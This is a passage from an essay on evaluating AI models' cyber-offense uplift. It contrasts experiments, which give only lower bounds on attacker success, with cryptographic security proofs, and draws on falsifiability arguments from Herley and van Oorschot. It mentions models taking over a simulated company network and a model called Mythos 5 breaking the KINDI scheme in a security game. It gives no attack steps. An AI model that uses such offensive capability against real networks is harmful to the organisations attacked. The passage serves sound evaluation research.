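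Nobody has a comparable way to turn one company's network into another's. If a model takes over AISI's simulated company, its chance of taking over other companies still has to be estimated using statistics and judgement. Shared software provides a partial link, because an attack that works on one copy of OpenSSL often works on others. But a model's failure to break into one company is little evidence that another is secure, since the second may be missing an update that the first installed.

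Labour can easily be added to the model's fees as wages, but a dollar total doesn't measure skill. An expert and a novice with $10,000 each don't have the same attacks available, and the polynomial-time adversary has no equivalent of not knowing how to do something. Bernstein and Lange's proposal to count the program that finds an attack among the attacker's resources comes closest, but it assumes that a program finds the attack. To apply it to a team of people working with an agent, somebody would have to decide how much computation a person's training counts as.

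An evaluator can avoid this by specifying the kind of attacker in advance, for instance computer science students with a week and $1,000. This makes the comparison precise, but it then covers only that kind of attacker.

### Proofs and experiments bound different things

The hardest obstacle would remain even if everyone agreed on targets and costs. A proof makes a statement about all attackers:

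for every adversary A, Adv(A) ≤ ε.

An experiment that measures one attacker's success gives a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve, but no upper bound.

This is especially a problem for uplift, which involves two attackers. Let S₁ be the highest success rate anyone could achieve with a model and S₀ the highest without it. The model's uplift is then S₁ − S₀. An experiment measures lower rates, s₁ and s₀, and their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on S₁ − S₀.

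For example, suppose a group with AI succeeds 30% of the time and a group without it succeeds 10% of the time, a measured difference of 20 percentage points. If better training could have raised the group without AI to 25%, and the AI group was already doing as well as possible, the true difference would be 5 points. If better use of the model could have raised the AI group to 60%, and the group without AI could not have improved, the true difference would be 50 points. Errors of this size are realistic, given how much a larger token budget alone improved the results in AISI's tests.

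Maleki and colleagues ran into the same problem in a much simpler setting. They timed three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on short number puzzles with a 12-second deadline. GPT-4o took 0.95 seconds on average, which allows 12 answers before the deadline. Its fastest tenth of responses took less than 0.54 seconds, and at that speed 22 answers would fit. Neither figure proves the theorem's assumption, which has to hold for the fastest channel any attacker could use. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing a cautious limit.

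Watanabe and Yasunaga point out that experiments can't verify the security of cryptographic schemes. Cryptographers instead use a reduction to show that any polynomial-time adversary who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. The remaining uncertainty is whether that problem is hard, and researchers rely on years of failed attacks against a few simple problems to judge this. A company network's security doesn't rest on a few problems that researchers can study for years, because it depends on thousands of programs and people, and changes every week.

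One good reply is that uplift can be defined as the help a model gives the average member of a specified group, rather than the best possible attacker. A randomised trial can estimate this average, with both an upper and a lower limit. The average may be the right quantity for a government worried about large numbers of amateur criminals. A low average is less reassuring if the worry is a single capable group that works out how to use the model far better than anyone in the trial did.

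Repeated failure is also evidence, and the harder a team has tried, the stronger that evidence is. But the history of AES and HAWK shows how much a new search method can change the results.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) explains why proofs alone can't fill this gap. A mathematical statement follows with certainty from its axioms and definitions, so no observation can contradict it. For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about any real system. Only observation can show whether a real system fits the definitions.

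They illustrate this with Newton's formula for a falling object, which assumes there is no air. The assumption works well for a brick and badly for a feather, and you can't tell which case applies by considering how reasonable it sounds. The security proof for SSH had the same weakness, because its decryption oracle described OpenSSH poorly.

Herley and van Oorschot also draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation. We learn nothing about the world from a claim that no observation could count against, and many security claims are of this kind. Herley argued in a 2016 paper that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a certain precaution is necessary. Even if a system without the precaution has survived for ten years, critics can reply that someone may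 break it tomorrow.

The claim that "this model provides no significant uplift" can't be refuted while "significant" is undefined, because the developer can dismiss any measured effect as too small to count. The claim that a novice can't complete a particular cyber range with the model for less than $10,000 is much more informative, because one novice who did so would refute it.

This is also the best argument for formal definitions. Herley and van Oorschot accept that deduction is useful for working out what follows from assumptions about the world, and say that specifying what would falsify a vague claim forces people to clarify it. A security game does this unusually well. KINDI's designers claimed that their scheme would withstand an adversary with specified queries and a specified goal, so Fluri and colleagues could turn the game into software, and Mythos 5 refuted the claim by winning.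 If the designers had claimed only that KINDI was highly secure, Fluri and colleagues would have had nothing definite to test.

Villa and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to the history of cryptography. Early designers relied on informal arguments and considered a scheme secure until someone broke it, with no rigorous way to measure its security. Schemes still failed after formal definitions were introduced, but the definitions made it easier to see which part had failed. Paterson and Watson could repair the definition for SSH because the old one stated exactly what the decryption oracle returned.

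The assumptions can be empirical. Maleki and colleagues' limit on each channel is a claim about networks, people and AI models, and one fast enough bot would refute it for a particular website. The operator could then measure the bot's speed, raise τ and recalculate the minimum number of channels without changing the theorem.
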